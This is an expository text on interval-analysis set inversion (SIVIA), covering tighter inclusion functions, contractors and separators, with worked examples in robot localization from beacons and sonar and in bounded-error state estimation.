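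In 1993, Jaulin and Walter found the memory needed for the stack "surprisingly limited", even with many parameters, and suggested keeping the finished boxes on disk. They named the exponential growth of computing time with dimension as the main limitation, and considered problems with fewer than ten parameters realistic. That limit makes sense only for coarser tolerances, since nine parameters would give around 10¹⁶ undecided boxes at 1% resolution, compared with about 10⁸ at 10%.

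A program can test the boxes in parallel on many processors, because the result for one box doesn't depend on the others. But in six dimensions, a thousandfold speed-up reduces ε only by a factor of about four, because 4⁵ is roughly 1,000.

The exponent n − 1 also depends on the undecided boxes staying near an edge. In the x − x example they fill the whole region, so their number grows as (w₀/ε)ⁿ.

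A poor choice of units can also waste boxes. In the motor example, the search ran over θ₁ from 0 to 100 and θ₂ from 0 to 0.2. If the program always cuts the longest side, it cuts θ₁ nine times before it cuts θ₂ once. At ε = 0.01, it would divide the range of θ₁ into up to 16,384 slices and that of θ₂ into only 32. Rescaling both parameters to run from 0 to 1 avoids this.

Kieffer and colleagues' version of SIVIA accepts any subpaving as its search region, so the user doesn't have to guess the right tolerance ε at the start. They can run it with a large ε, look at the result, and run it again with a smaller ε on the outer approximation alone.

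### Compared with random sampling

Random sampling becomes more efficient than SIVIA for estimating the volume of a solution set as the dimension n grows. If a fraction p of the root box is acceptable, N random points estimate p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N) in any dimension. The fraction that SIVIA leaves undecided is proportional to ε, and the number of tests grows as (1/ε)^(n−1), so after N tests this fraction is proportional to N^(−1/(n−1)). It shrinks as 1/N in two dimensions, which is faster than the sampling error, and as 1/√N in three, which is the same rate. In six dimensions, halving the undecided fraction takes 32 times as many tests, while halving the sampling error takes four times as many points.

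SIVIA works very well on the quarter ring. At ε = 1/128, 6,379 tests confine the area to an interval 0.078 wide. With 10,000 random points, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.27 wide, and such intervals miss the true area 5% of the time.

Sampling can't certify a region or prove that there are no solutions, whatever the dimension. If 10,000 random points all fail, we can conclude only that, with 95% confidence, less than about 0.03% of the region is acceptable. But sampling is the sensible choice from about four dimensions up if the only goal is to estimate the size of the acceptable set.

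### Tighter inclusion functions

A tighter inclusion function lets the program decide boxes earlier. It can't remove the boxes that really do contain both acceptable and unacceptable points, so it lowers the constant in the box count but leaves the exponent at n − 1. (Contractors, the subject of the next section, save tests by shrinking boxes before cutting them.)

Every x in [−3, 4] satisfies the earlier requirement that x² + 2x + 4 lie in [0, 30]. Counting the tests needed to prove this gives a small comparison.

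| Inclusion function | Output on [−3, 4] | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formula as written | [−2, 28] | 7 |
| Mean value form | [−29.75, 40.25] | 7 |
| Remainder form | [−21, 56] | 5 |
| Bernstein coefficients | [−7, 28] | 3 |
| Rewritten as (x + 1)² + 3 | [3, 28] | 1 |

The remainder form gives the widest output on the full interval but needs fewer tests than the formula as written. Output width on the root box is therefore a poor predictor of how many tests a run needs.

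The Bernstein method applies only to polynomials. Benhamou and colleagues describe Garloff and Graf's use of it for polynomial inequalities. It rewrites the polynomial on the given box as a weighted average of certain coefficients, with nonnegative weights that sum to one, so the polynomial's values lie between the smallest and largest coefficients. For x² + 2x + 4 on [−3, 4], the coefficients are 7, −7 and 28, so the values lie between −7 and 28.

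The remainder form comes from Khajenejad and Yong (2021), in *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability*. Suppose f has slopes between a and b on the interval [l, u], where a is negative and b positive. Write

f(x) = (f(x) − bx) + bx.

The first part never rises and the second never falls, so each takes its largest and smallest values at the endpoints. Adding these up gives

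f(u) − b(u − l) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(l) + b(u − l).

Using a in place of b gives a second pair of bounds, and the program keeps the better bound on each side. If f only rises or only falls on the interval, the method uses a slope of zero and returns the exact range. This is why it does well in the comparison above, where after two cuts it gets the exact range [3.0625, 7] on [−3, −1.25]. The formula as written gives [−0.4375, 10.5] there, so the program has to cut the interval again. However, the method needs bounds on the slopes, and with n variables the program may have to try 2ⁿ combinations for each output.

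Khajenejad and Yong prove that the overestimate shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box, which is the same rate as for the formula as written. But in two of their numerical examples, the reported bounds leave out values that the function takes. In one, f is the sum of all ten cubic monomials in three variables, and each variable lies in [−2, 2]. They report [−54.4, 54.4] for the remainder form and [−80, 80] for the formula as written. At (2, 2, 2) each of the ten terms equals 8, so f reaches 80, which is outside the first interval. In the other, they report an upper bound of about 2.75 for x·arctan(x² − 2x + 5) on [1, 3], although the function is about 4.34 at x = 3.

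These examples therefore can't support the claim that the remainder form is tighter, but the derivation above doesn't depend on them. Khajenejad and Yong say that no inclusion function is tightest in every case and recommend intersecting the results of several. Their form can replace the usual one inside SIVIA. However, their simulations bound the states of six dynamical systems over time and don't measure how many boxes the form would save in a paving.

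Su, Zha and colleagues (2018), in *Interval Superposition Arithmetic for Guaranteed Parameter Estimation*, did measure this for a different method. Interval superposition arithmetic cuts each axis into N pieces and stores one interval for each piece. To bound f on a cell of the grid, it adds one stored interval from each axis. For the ring function with N = 4, the four pieces of each axis get the intervals [0, 1], [1, 4], [4, 9] and [9, 16]. These eight intervals reproduce all sixteen entries in the earlier table of unit squares. For example, the entry for [2, 3] × [0, 1] is [4, 9] + [0, 1] = [4, 10]. In n dimensions, the method stores nN intervals to describe Nⁿ cells.

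The ring function suits this method perfectly because it is a sum of single-variable functions. For other functions, operations such as multiplication add an error term that widens the result.

Su and colleagues compared their method with a basic SIVIA on a chemical reaction model with two unknown rate constants and 15 simulated measurements, each with an error bound of ±0.001. They wrote both programs in the same language and tried N = 2, 10 and 20. For every N, the new method needed fewer iterations and left fewer undecided boxes, but it used more processor time because each iteration took longer. They describe their code as a prototype, so a better implementation might narrow the difference, but computing the set to arbitrary accuracy still takes exponential time.

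They also found that their method gives tighter bounds than Taylor models (polynomials with an interval for the error) on large domains and looser ones on small domains, such as a square of side 0.1. This is a disadvantage in SIVIA, because most of its tests are on small boxes. In the ring run at ε = 1/32, for example, 800 of the 1,579 tests are on pieces cut from squares only 1/16 wide.

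## Contractors and separators

When SIVIA can't decide a box, it cuts the box in half, even if part of it would be easy to rule out. In the ring example, the box [0, 1] × [0, 4] is undecided, but no point with x₂ above 3 is acceptable, because x₂² alone exceeds 9. A contractor uses this kind of reasoning to shrink a box before the program cuts it.

Rohou (2026), in *Contractor Filters*, defines a contractor for a set X as an operator C that turns any box [x] into a box C([x]) with two properties:

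- C([x]) ⊆ [x], so the box can only shrink.
- X ∩ [x] ⊆ C([x]), so the box keeps all its solutions.

An operator that returns every box unchanged is still a contractor, because the definition doesn't require it to remove anything. SIVIA's outside test is also a contractor if it returns the empty set when F([x]) doesn't intersect Y and the whole box otherwise. A contractor is called minimal if it returns the smallest box that contains all the solutions in [x]. A weaker contractor leads to extra cuts, but it can't make the result wrong.

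### Forward-backward propagation

The usual way to build a contractor from a formula is forward-backward propagation, also called HC4-Revise after one version of it. The program breaks the formula into elementary operations, which form a tree with the variables at the bottom and the output at the top. For the ring, these operations are a = x₁², b = x₂² and y = a + b. The program then works up the tree to find the range of each quantity, applies the requirement to the output, and works back down, solving each operation for its inputs.

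| Step | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward | a = [0, 1]² | [0, 1] |
| Forward | b = [0, 4]² | [0, 16] |
| Forward | y = a + b | [0, 17] |
| Requirement | y ∩ [4, 9] | [4, 9] |
| Backward | a ∩ (y − b) = [0, 1] ∩ [−12, 9] | [0, 1] |
| Backward | b ∩ (y − a) = [0, 16] ∩ [3, 9] | [3, 9] |
| Backward | x₁ from x₁² = a | [0, 1] |
| Backward | x₂ from x₂² = b | [√3, 3] |

One pass cuts x₂ from [0, 4] to [√3, 3], or about [1.73, 3], and removes 68% of the box without any bisection. No contractor could remove more of this box, because (1, √3) and (0, 3) are both solutions.

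If x₂ had started in [−4, 4], the last step would have produced two pieces, [−3, −√3] and [√3, 3]. A contractor has to return a single box, so it would return [−3, 3], and the program would remove the gap between the pieces only after cutting the box.

### Combining contractors

Most problems have several requirements. Chabert and Jaulin (2009), in *Contractor Programming*, treat contractors as building blocks that a user can combine into new ones:

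| Operation | Box returned | Solutions it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intersection | C₁([x]) ∩ C₂([x]) | X₁ ∩ X₂ |
| Union | smallest box containing C₁([x]) and C₂([x]) | X₁ ∪ X₂ |
| Composition | C₁(C₂([x])) | X₁ ∩ X₂ |

Composition serves the same purpose as intersection but usually gives a smaller box, because the second contractor starts from the box left by the first. Two requirements from Jaulin's *Interval Constraint Propagation with Application to Bounded-Error estimation* (2000) show the difference. Suppose x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − x₂ must both lie in [−1, 1], and the search starts from [−10, 10] × [−10, 10]. The contractor for the first requirement alone shrinks the interval for x₂ to [−5.5, 5.5], and the contractor for the second alone removes nothing, so intersecting the two results gives [−10, 10] × [−5.5, 5.5]. Applying the second contractor after the first also shrinks the interval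 for x₁ to [−6.5, 6.5].

The interval for x₁ is now narrower, so the first requirement can narrow the interval for x₂ again. Jaulin's program cycles through the requirements until a full cycle changes the box by less than a set amount.

Chabert and Jaulin's paving program applies a list of contractors to each box in turn. The program saves whatever a contractor removes in that contractor's own list, and bisects the box only when none of the contractors can shrink it further. The tolerance is also a contractor, which empties any box of width ε or less, so its list holds the undecided boxes.

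This arrangement also works for problems other than set inversion. For example, the program can check whether one set lies inside another without mapping either in full. The user supplies one contractor that removes only points outside the first set and another that removes only points inside the second. No removed point can be a counterexample, so if the contractors together remove every point in the search region, the first set lies inside the second within that region.

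### Adding the inner approximation

A contractor for X can't remove anything from a box that contains only solutions. A program that uses only the contractor will keep cutting such a box until the pieces reach the tolerance, without proving that they lie inside X. Desrochers and Jaulin (2017), in *Minkowski Operations of Sets with Application to Robot Localization*, illustrate this with a ring of radii 1 and 2, for which the contractor gives only an outer approximation. Benhamou and colleagues mention floor design in civil engineering, where keeping a point that isn't a solution could result in a structure that can't physically exist.

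One remedy is to keep SIVIA's inside test and add contraction to it, as Jaulin did in 2000. The test identifies boxes that lie wholly inside X, but it can't separate the part of a mixed box that lies in X from the rest. A contractor for the complement of X can do this, because it removes only points outside the complement, all of which are solutions.

Jaulin and Desrochers (2014), in *Introduction to the Algebra of Separators with Application to Path Planning*, call a pair of outer and inner contractors a separator. The outer contractor removes points outside X, the inner contractor removes points inside X, and the two boxes they return must together cover the original box. For a requirement f(x) ≤ 0, the outer contractor comes from f(x) ≤ 0 and the inner one from f(x) ≥ 0. Both constraints include zero so that the edge of X stays in both boxes.

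Take the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 9 on the same box, [0, 1] × [0, 4]. As before, b stands for x₂².

| Contractor | Requirement used | Range of b | Range of x₂ | Part removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outer | y in [0, 9] | [0, 9] | [0, 3] | x₂ above 3, proved outside |
| Inner | y in [9, 17] | [8, 16] | [√8, 4] | x₂ below √8, proved inside |

Only the strip [0, 1] × [√8, 3] remains, with an area of about 0.17. Plain SIVIA needs 31 tests at ε = 1/4 to reduce the undecided area of this box to 0.31, and 59 tests at ε = 1/8 to reduce it to 0.16. The separator used two forward-backward passes, each taking perhaps two or three times as much computation as a plain test.

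Apart from the explicit outside list and the check for an empty box, the paving algorithm is Jaulin and Desrochers':

```
put the root box on the stack
while the stack is not empty:
    take the top box [x] off the stack
    compute [x_in] and [x_out] with the two contractors
    add the part of [x] outside [x_in]  to the inside list
    add the part of [x] outside [x_out] to the outside list
    replace [x] by [x_in] ∩ [x_out]
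    if [x] is empty:           go on to the next box
    else if w([x]) ≤ ε:        add [x] to the undecided list
    else:                      bisect [x] and put both halves on the stack
```

The removed parts needn't be boxes. In two dimensions, taking a smaller box out of a larger one can leave an L, a U or a closed frame. Chabert and Jaulin avoid describing these shapes by storing the shrunken box as a child of the original one in a tree.

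The ring is harder than the disc because its complement has two parts, f(x) ≤ 4 and f(x) ≥ 9. On [0, 1] × [0, 4], the first part restricts x₂ to [0, 2] and the second restricts it to [√8, 4]. Every point with x₂ between 2 and √8 is acceptable, but the inner contractor removes nothing because the smallest box containing both pieces is the starting box. The outer contractor shrinks x₂ to [√3, 3] as before. The program then cuts x₂ at about 2.37, and the inner contractor shrinks the two halves to the strips [√3, 2] and [√8, 3].

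### The algebra of separators

Separators combine much as contractors do:

| Set wanted | Inner contractor | Outer contractor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁ ∩ X₂ | union of the two inner ones | intersection of the two outer ones |
| X₁ ∪ X₂ | intersection of the two inner ones | union of the two outer ones |
| Complement of X₁ | outer one of X₁ | inner one of X₁ |

The last row has no counterpart for single contractors. A contractor removes only points outside X, but the part it keeps may contain points both inside and outside X, so swapping the removed and kept parts doesn't give a contractor for the complement.

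Jaulin and Desrochers use the complement in a two-dimensional version of the wire loop game, in which a player moves a loop along a bent wire without touching it. The player is a robot arm with two joints, and the loop is a short segment at its end. The wire is the edge of a region Y, and the segment must keep one end inside Y and the other outside. If f₂ and f₃ give the positions of the two ends for each pair of joint angles, the acceptable pairs are f₂⁻¹(Y) ∩ f₃⁻¹(complement of Y). Separators let the user enter this expression directly, whereas with contractors alone the user would also have to work out its complement by hand and build a second contractor from it.

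Y doesn't need a formula either. In this example, a list of line segments and arcs could describe its edge. A contractor for the edge returns the smallest box around the parts of the edge that lie in [x]. The regions it removes contain no edge, so the program can test one point in each connected region to find out whether that region is inside or outside Y.

### Inverting only the boundary

A separator built from two contractors does some of its work twice. In the disc example, both passes began by computing the same ranges for a, b and y. Jaulin (2021), in *A boundary approach for set inversion*, avoids this by contracting on the boundary of Y alone. For the disc, the relevant boundary is the single value 9. The backward step then gives

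b ∩ (9 − a) = [0, 16] ∩ [8, 9] = [8, 9],

so x₂ lies in [√8, 3]. This is the same strip as before, after one pass instead of two.

The program still has to label the removed parts. Outputs below 9 are acceptable, and x₁² + x₂² increases with x₂ on this box, so the part below the strip is inside the solution set and the part above it is outside. Jaulin gives rules for passing these labels back through sums and squares, and the rules only require comparing endpoints. Computing both the inner and outer approximations then takes about as much computation as finding the boundary alone.

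The method relies on f mapping every boundary point of the preimage to the boundary of Y. This holds if f is continuous and defined everywhere. A boundary point has acceptable and unacceptable inputs arbitrarily close to it, so by continuity there are points inside and outside Y arbitrarily close to its output.

Inverting only the boundary of Y can miss part of the preimage's boundary if f is undefined somewhere. In Jaulin's example, f(x) = √(x² − 1) and Y = [−2, 2], so the preimage is [−√5, −1] ∪ [1, √5]. The points −1 and 1 are on its boundary because f is undefined between them. A program that inverted only −2 and 2 would miss these points because f is 0 at both, and 0 is inside Y.

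The converse problem, where inverting the boundary of Y gives points that are not on the boundary of the preimage, is less serious. For f(x) = x² and Y = [0, 4], the preimage is [−2, 2], but inverting the boundary values 0 and 4 gives −2, 0 and 2. The program then keeps an undecided box around 0 even though there are solutions on both sides. *Boundary Approach to Characterize the Inner and Outer Approximation of the Image of a Disk* (Godard, Jaulin and Massé, 2025) describes similar "fake boundaries" in computing images, where they make the inner approximation smaller than it should be. The paper also proposes a way to detect and remove them.

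### How much contraction saves

In his 2000 paper, Jaulin compared SIVIA with and without contraction on a model that adds two exponentials,

p₁·exp(−p₂t) + p₃·exp(−p₄t),

with four unknown parameters and ten measurements. With contraction and ε = 0.2, the program took 15 seconds on a 133 MHz Pentium. Without it, at ε = 0.1, the program took eight minutes.

The 32-fold difference overstates the gain in speed because the tolerances differ. In four dimensions, halving ε multiplies the number of undecided boxes by roughly eight to sixteen, so at equal tolerance plain SIVIA might have needed between half a minute and a minute. The tighter enclosure is better evidence for contraction than the speed difference, since the version with contraction produced it despite a coarser tolerance.

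Often a user wants only the possible range of each parameter. Together these ranges form the smallest box containing the solution set, which Jaulin calls its interval hull. A full paving is wasteful here because it covers the whole boundary, most of which does not affect the ranges. Jaulin's algorithm keeps a spanned box, the smallest one containing the solutions found so far. From the centre of each new box, it solves for the acceptable values along each axis and uses their endpoints to enlarge the spanned box. It then contracts the new box and drops it from the search if the box extends little or not at all beyond the spanned box, even if the algorithm has not determined whether its points are solutions.

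On the same model, with ε = 0.001, the algorithm took less than eight seconds. It placed the lower limit of p₁ between 17.05 and 17.2 and the upper limit between 26.79 and 27. Milanese and Vicino's signomial method had taken ten minutes on a slower computer and produced wider brackets. After adjusting for the slower computer, Jaulin estimated that his algorithm was about eight times faster.

The number of boxes can be a poor guide to running time when each box takes more work to process. Desrochers and Jaulin located a robot from six sonar readings with 205 boxes, but the run took 127 seconds, or about 0.6 seconds per box. Their separator has to compare whole sonar cones with a map stored as an image. They say that earlier methods could not have produced an inner approximation for this problem. By contrast, one of Chabert and Jaulin's examples, with a short formula and two variables, produced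 17,768 boxes in about 1.2 seconds.

### Where contraction stops helping

Forward-backward propagation suffers from the dependency effect in both directions. Suppose x − x + x must lie in [0, 0.5]. The expression equals x, so on [−1, 1] the solutions are [0, 0.5]. But for the first occurrence of x, the program computes [0, 0.5] + [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2.5]. This interval contains all of [−1, 1], as do the intervals for the other two occurrences, so the program removes nothing.

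Chabert and Jaulin encountered this problem in practice with the model 20·exp(−p₁t) − 8·exp(−p₂t) and ten measurements whose times were known only as intervals. Each time t occurs twice in the model. A standard contractor and inside test found very few inner boxes and gave a loose outer approximation. Treating the ten times as variables would have raised the number of dimensions from two to twelve, so they split each time interval inside the contractor instead, which kept the search two-dimensional. This gave a much better paving, but the run took 26 seconds for 18,249 boxes, compared with 1.2 seconds for about the same number in their simpler example.

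Special-purpose contractors can also handle repeated variables. A general quadratic inequality in two variables contains each variable three times. *Optimal separator for an ellipse* (2023) builds a separator for such sets from the geometry of the curve, and reports that classical contractors need more bisections. *Optimal separator for an hyperbola; Application to localization* (2023) does the same for the area bounded by a hyperbola. *Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to build efficient contractors; Application to TDoA localization* (2023) treats the difference between a point's distances to two fixed stations, in which each coordinate occurs twice. It finds the extreme values of this difference on a box from the conditions that hold at a maximum or minimum. The program then bisects only boxes that cross the boundary of the solution set.

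Even without repeated variables, propagation can stall when each requirement is weak on its own. In the earlier example with x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − x₂, repeated rounds shrink the box only towards [−3, 3] × [−2, 2]. The smallest box containing the solutions is [−1, 1] × [−2/3, 2/3], a third as wide in each direction. If the requirements are instead that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie in [−1, 1], propagation can't shrink [−10, 10] × [−10, 10] at all. For each value of x₁ in the box, some x₂ satisfies the first requirement and some x₂ satisfies the second, but the program never checks whether a single x₂ satisfies both.

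There are several ways round this:

- **Add a redundant requirement.** Jaulin adds the two requirements together to get 2x₁ in [−2, 2], which immediately reduces x₁ to [−1, 1]. Choosing useful additions is often difficult. His exponential model would allow 540 more formulas of this kind, and using all of them would make each round too slow.
- **Solve the equations together.** In the 2021 paper, Jaulin treats a pair of linear expressions as one operation and inverts its matrix. For x₁ + 2x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in [−1, 1], this gives the smallest box in one step.
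- **Try to remove thin slices.** Chabert and Jaulin describe this technique, called shaving. With x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, take the slice where x₁ is in [9, 10]. The first requirement forces x₂ below −8 and the second forces it above 8, so the slice is empty and the program can discard it. Repeating this with thin enough slices brings the box close to [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], at the price of many extra contractions.

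Contraction also removes little where the boundary runs diagonally across a box. For the disc of radius 3, the box [2, 2.25] × [2, 2.25] shrinks only to about [2, 2.236] × [2, 2.236] and keeps 89% of its area. The separator left 4% of the area of [0, 1] × [0, 4], where the boundary is nearly parallel to one side. A contractor can shrink a single box with little computation even in many dimensions, but like a tighter inclusion function, it reduces the number of boxes in a paving only by a constant factor.

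### Software

Gilles Chabert developed Ibex, a C++ library of contractors, and Quimper, a language for combining them, which he and Jaulin presented in 2009. They called the software a prototype and announced an open-source project to continue it. The Python code that Jaulin published with his 2021 paper uses Ibex through pyIbex, an interface that supplies ready-made forward-backward contractors. In October 2026, Rohou described Codac as an open-source library with contractors and separators for locating robots and estimating the states of moving systems.

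## Estimating parameters, positions and states

The opening motor example was a bounded-error estimation problem whose solution set was a single region. Other models have solution sets made up of several separate regions.

Jaulin tested contraction on the model p₁·exp(−p₂t) + p₃·exp(−p₄t). If the parameter vector (20, 0.5, 8, 0.1) is consistent with the data, so is (8, 0.1, 20, 0.5), because it only swaps the two terms. When the search region includes both, SIVIA returns both, usually in two separate regions, while a least-squares program returns only one. Averaging the two would be worse, since it gives 28·exp(−0.3t), which predicts 1.4 at t = 10, where both original vectors predict 3.1.

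The second region is harmless here because it describes the same curve with the terms renamed. When the unknowns are a robot's coordinates, however, two regions are two different places where the robot could be.

### Finding a robot on a map

A robot's pose is its two coordinates and its heading. *Initial Localization by Set Inversion* (Meizel, Lévêque and colleagues, 2002) estimates all three from range readings and a map of walls. A simulator predicts each sensor's reading at any given pose, and localization means inverting the simulator.

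In the simulated example, the robot stands where two corridors meet. The distances are accurate to ±2%, and the reflecting point may lie up to 10 degrees to either side of the sensor's direction. The root box is [−0.5, 4.5] m × [−0.5, 3] m × [0°, 360°], which allows any heading, and the tolerance is 0.02 m. When the two corridors are equally wide, the inner and outer approximations each consist of two disconnected sets. One contains the simulated pose, and the other contains poses in which the robot faces different walls but would get the same readings.

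A method that tracks a single estimate has to choose one of these, and if it chooses wrongly, later readings may not correct it. It also has to match each reading to a wall before it can compute anything. SIVIA doesn't need to do this matching beforehand, because the simulator computes which wall each sensor would detect from a given pose.

### Three beacons

Locating a robot from its distances to known beacons is a simpler problem that we can check by hand. Suppose the beacons are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 3), with all lengths in metres, and the robot measures distances of 1.41, 3.16 and 2.24, each accurate to ±0.2. Each reading confines the robot to a ring around one beacon, and the solution set is the intersection of the three rings.

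For the box [0.9, 1.1] × [0.9, 1.1] and the beacon at (4, 0), x₁ − 4 lies in [−3.1, −2.9], so its square lies in [8.41, 9.61]. Adding x₂², which lies in [0.81, 1.21], gives [9.22, 10.82]. The square root, which is the distance to the beacon, lies in [3.03, 3.29] after outward rounding. The same steps bound the distances to the other two beacons.

| Beacon | Distances from the box | Allowed distances | Result |
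| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | [1.27, 1.56] | [1.21, 1.61] | inside |
| (4, 0) | [3.03, 3.29] | [2.96, 3.36] | inside |
| (0, 3) | [2.10, 2.38] | [2.04, 2.44] | inside |

All three distances stay within their limits, so every position in the box agrees with every reading.

The third beacon distinguishes the robot's position from its mirror image. The first two beacons lie on the x₁ axis, so the box [0.9, 1.1] × [−1.1, −0.9] also passes their tests. Its distances to the third beacon, at (0, 3), lie in [4.00, 4.25], above the limit of 2.44, so the program rejects it.

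### Sonar and if-statements

Sonar is harder to model than beacons because the sensor emits a cone of sound and measures the distance to whatever reflects it first. In *Robust autonomous robot localization using interval analysis* (2000), Kieffer, Jaulin and colleagues locate a wheeled robot that has a belt of cheap ultrasonic sensors. The map is a list of wall segments that each reflect sound on only one side.

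The remoteness of a wall from a sensor is the distance to the nearest point of the wall inside the sensor's cone. If the sensor is behind the wall, or the cone misses it, the remoteness is infinite. The predicted reading is the smallest remoteness of any wall, which accounts for a near wall hiding a far one. A pose agrees with a reading if this prediction falls within the reading's error bounds.

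Two faster tests reject many poses early. The first rejects any pose that would put the robot outside the room. The second takes the shortest distance that the reading allows and finds the point that far ahead of the sensor. If the sensor is inside the room and this point is outside, the sound would have hit a wall before travelling that distance, so the pose can't be right.

Remoteness has no single formula. A program computes it with if-statements, and on a box of poses the condition may hold for some poses and fail for others. Kieffer and colleagues handle this with a function adapted from earlier work by Kearfott:

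χ(t, y, z) = y if t is true, and z if t is false.

When the condition t is undecided, the interval version returns the smallest interval containing both [y] and [z]. *Set inversion for χ-algorithms with application to guaranteed robot localization* presents this as a general extension of SIVIA, which until then had handled only explicit functions and programs without branches.

Suppose that for some box of poses, a wall 2 to 2.1 metres away may or may not lie in the cone, and the next wall is 5 to 5.2 metres away. The program predicts a reading of [2, 5.2]. A measured distance of 4 lies in this interval although neither wall could produce it, so the box stays undecided. After further cuts, most of the pieces have only one wall in view, and the program can reject them. But the predicted distance jumps at poses where the cone just touches the edge of the near wall, and boxes containing such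 poses stay undecided at any tolerance. The earlier convergence argument fails there because it requires a continuous function.

### Wrong readings

A single wrong reading can empty the solution set. Suppose the third beacon distance is read as 3.24 metres instead of 2.24. The positions that agree with the other two readings are between 1.90 and 2.70 metres from that beacon, or between 3.69 and 4.43 if they are near the mirror image. None is between 3.04 and 3.44 metres away, as the wrong reading requires, so the solution set is empty, which at least shows that something is wrong.

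A larger error can be worse because the wrong result can look plausible. If the third distance is measured as 4.24, positions near (1, −1) agree with all three readings and positions near (1, 1) don't, so the program returns a small region that doesn't contain the robot.

The usual remedy is to let some of the requirements fail. The q-relaxed intersection of ℓ sets contains every point that belongs to at least ℓ − q of them. It is the ordinary intersection when q = 0 and the union when q = ℓ − 1. A program can classify a box as inside if at least ℓ − q requirements hold throughout it, outside if more than q fail throughout it, and undecided otherwise. In an example from Kieffer and colleagues, a box satisfies two of four requirements throughout, fails one throughout, and is undecided for the other. The box is therefore outside for q = 0, undecided for q = 1 and inside for q = 2.

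With the faulty reading of 3.24 and q = 1, the robot's true position is back in the solution set. But each pair of the three rings crosses in two places, so the set now has six separate pieces, only one of which contains the true position. A fourth beacon at (4, 3) with a correct reading of 3.61 would leave two of these pieces, one around (1, 1) and one around (1.5, 0.2).

Meizel and colleagues tried this on a real robot in a hall. One sensor had failed, and the map consisted of five walls, without the steps and other objects in the hall. They allowed 16 of the 24 readings to be wrong. With a root box of [−0.5, 5] m × [−0.5, 6] m × [0°, 360°] and a tolerance of 0.02 m, the run took 12 seconds on a 600 MHz Pentium. If the program measures headings in radians, a full grid at that tolerance would have about 28 million cells.

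The result is guaranteed only if at most q readings are wrong, and the computation cannot confirm this. Raising q until the solution set is no longer empty gives only the smallest number of errors that could explain the data. In the example with 4.24, the set is already nonempty at q = 0 although one reading is wrong. A larger q makes the assumption more likely to hold but lets in more false poses. With q = 16 in the hall, a false pose only had to match eight readings.

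### Following a moving state

A moving robot can combine readings from different times if it has a model of its motion. Its state, usually position and velocity, follows

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, wₖ) and yₖ = h(xₖ) + vₖ,

where wₖ is an unknown disturbance, vₖ is the measurement error, and both lie in known boxes. Kieffer, Jaulin and Walter (2002), in *Guaranteed recursive non-linear state bounding using interval analysis*, alternate two steps:

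1. **Prediction.** Compute the image of the current set under f, for all the possible disturbances. This gives every state the system could be in next.
2. **Correction.** Keep only those states whose predicted output agrees with the new measurement. This is set inversion with h, and SIVIA can do it with the predicted set as its search region.

A program that could compute both steps exactly would find the smallest set guaranteed to contain the state, given the measurements so far, without having to go back to old measurements. Kieffer and colleagues believed theirs was the first method guaranteed to enclose the state of a nonlinear system with both disturbances and measurement errors.

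The example is a bouncing ball of radius 0.2 m. Its initial height is between 3 and 6 m, and its initial velocity is between −3 and 3 m/s. It loses 10% to 25% of its energy at each bounce. A sensor measures only the height, to within 0.1 m, every 0.1 seconds for 2.4 seconds. The search box is [0, 8] m × [−12, 12] m/s.

The simulated ball starts at rest at 5 m, so it hits the floor at 9.8 m/s after 0.98 seconds and leaves it at about 8.8 m/s. At one second, the computed set includes both a ball still falling fast and one already rising fast. Averaging the two would give a velocity close to zero, which is impossible so near the floor, so the program returns a separate box for each outcome of the if-statement instead of the single interval that χ would give.

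The method has two theoretical guarantees. The computed set contains the state if the bounds hold and the search box is large enough. It also comes as close as desired to the exact set over any fixed number of steps if ε is small enough and f is Lipschitz, meaning that the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. The bounce violates the Lipschitz condition because two nearly identical states can end up with opposite velocities. Even where the condition holds, the proof's worst-case error bound grows at least threefold per step, or by a factor of about 280 billion over 24 steps, so the theorem gives little help in choosing ε.

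### Computing an image

The prediction step needs the image of a set, which SIVIA doesn't compute. A program can test whether x belongs to the preimage f⁻¹(Y) by evaluating f(x) and checking whether the result is in Y. To test whether y belongs to the image f(X), it has to decide whether f(x) = y has a solution in X, which may mean solving a nonlinear system for each y.

The algorithm ImageSp avoids these equations by working forward from X. Kieffer and colleagues describe it in their paper on subpavings as three steps:

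1. **Mince.** Cut every box of X until all the pieces are narrower than ε.
2. **Evaluate.** Apply the inclusion function to each piece. The resulting boxes cover the image but usually overlap.
3. **Regularize.** Replace the overlapping boxes with a regular subpaving that contains them. This is itself a set inversion, using the identity function.

Take f(x) = x² − x on [0, 2], whose true image is [−0.25, 2]. Interval arithmetic on the whole interval gives [0, 4] − [0, 2] = [−2, 4]. Mincing it into four pieces gives the following:

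| Piece | Computed output |
| --- | --- |
| [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.25] |
| [0.5, 1] | [−0.75, 0.5] |
| [1, 1.5] | [−0.5, 1.25] |
| [1.5, 2] | [0.25, 2.5] |

Their union is [−0.75, 2.5], which is much closer to the true image. Regularizing may widen it slightly to fit the boxes of the tree.

Mincing takes a lot of computation because it also cuts up the interior of X, where SIVIA would keep large boxes. At 1% resolution in three dimensions, mincing a solid cube produces a million pieces, whereas the layer along a simple boundary has about 10,000. The disturbances add further dimensions to mince.

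If f has an inverse and the disturbances are negligible, SIVIA can do the prediction as well, because the image of X under f is the preimage of X under f⁻¹. For many physical models, inverting f only means running the model backwards in time.

### Proving that outputs are reachable

ImageSp gives only an outer approximation. In the table, the piece [1.5, 2] gives [0.25, 2.5], which includes 2.3, although no input in [0, 2] produces that value. An inner approximation would help in designing a robot arm, for example, because the designer must be sure the arm can reach the whole work area.

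Goldsztejn and Jaulin (2010), in *Inner Approximation of the Range of Vector-Valued Functions*, give a test for functions that have as many outputs as inputs and are continuously differentiable. A box [y] lies wholly in the image of a box [x] if three conditions hold:

- [y] contains no output of a point on the boundary of [x].
- [y] contains no output of a singular point, where the determinant of the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives of f) is zero.
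- At least one point of [x] has its output in [y].

Every point on the edge of the image comes from the boundary of [x] or from a singular point. The first two conditions therefore ensure that [y] does not meet the edge, so [y] lies either wholly inside the image or wholly outside it. The third condition rules out the possibility that it lies outside.

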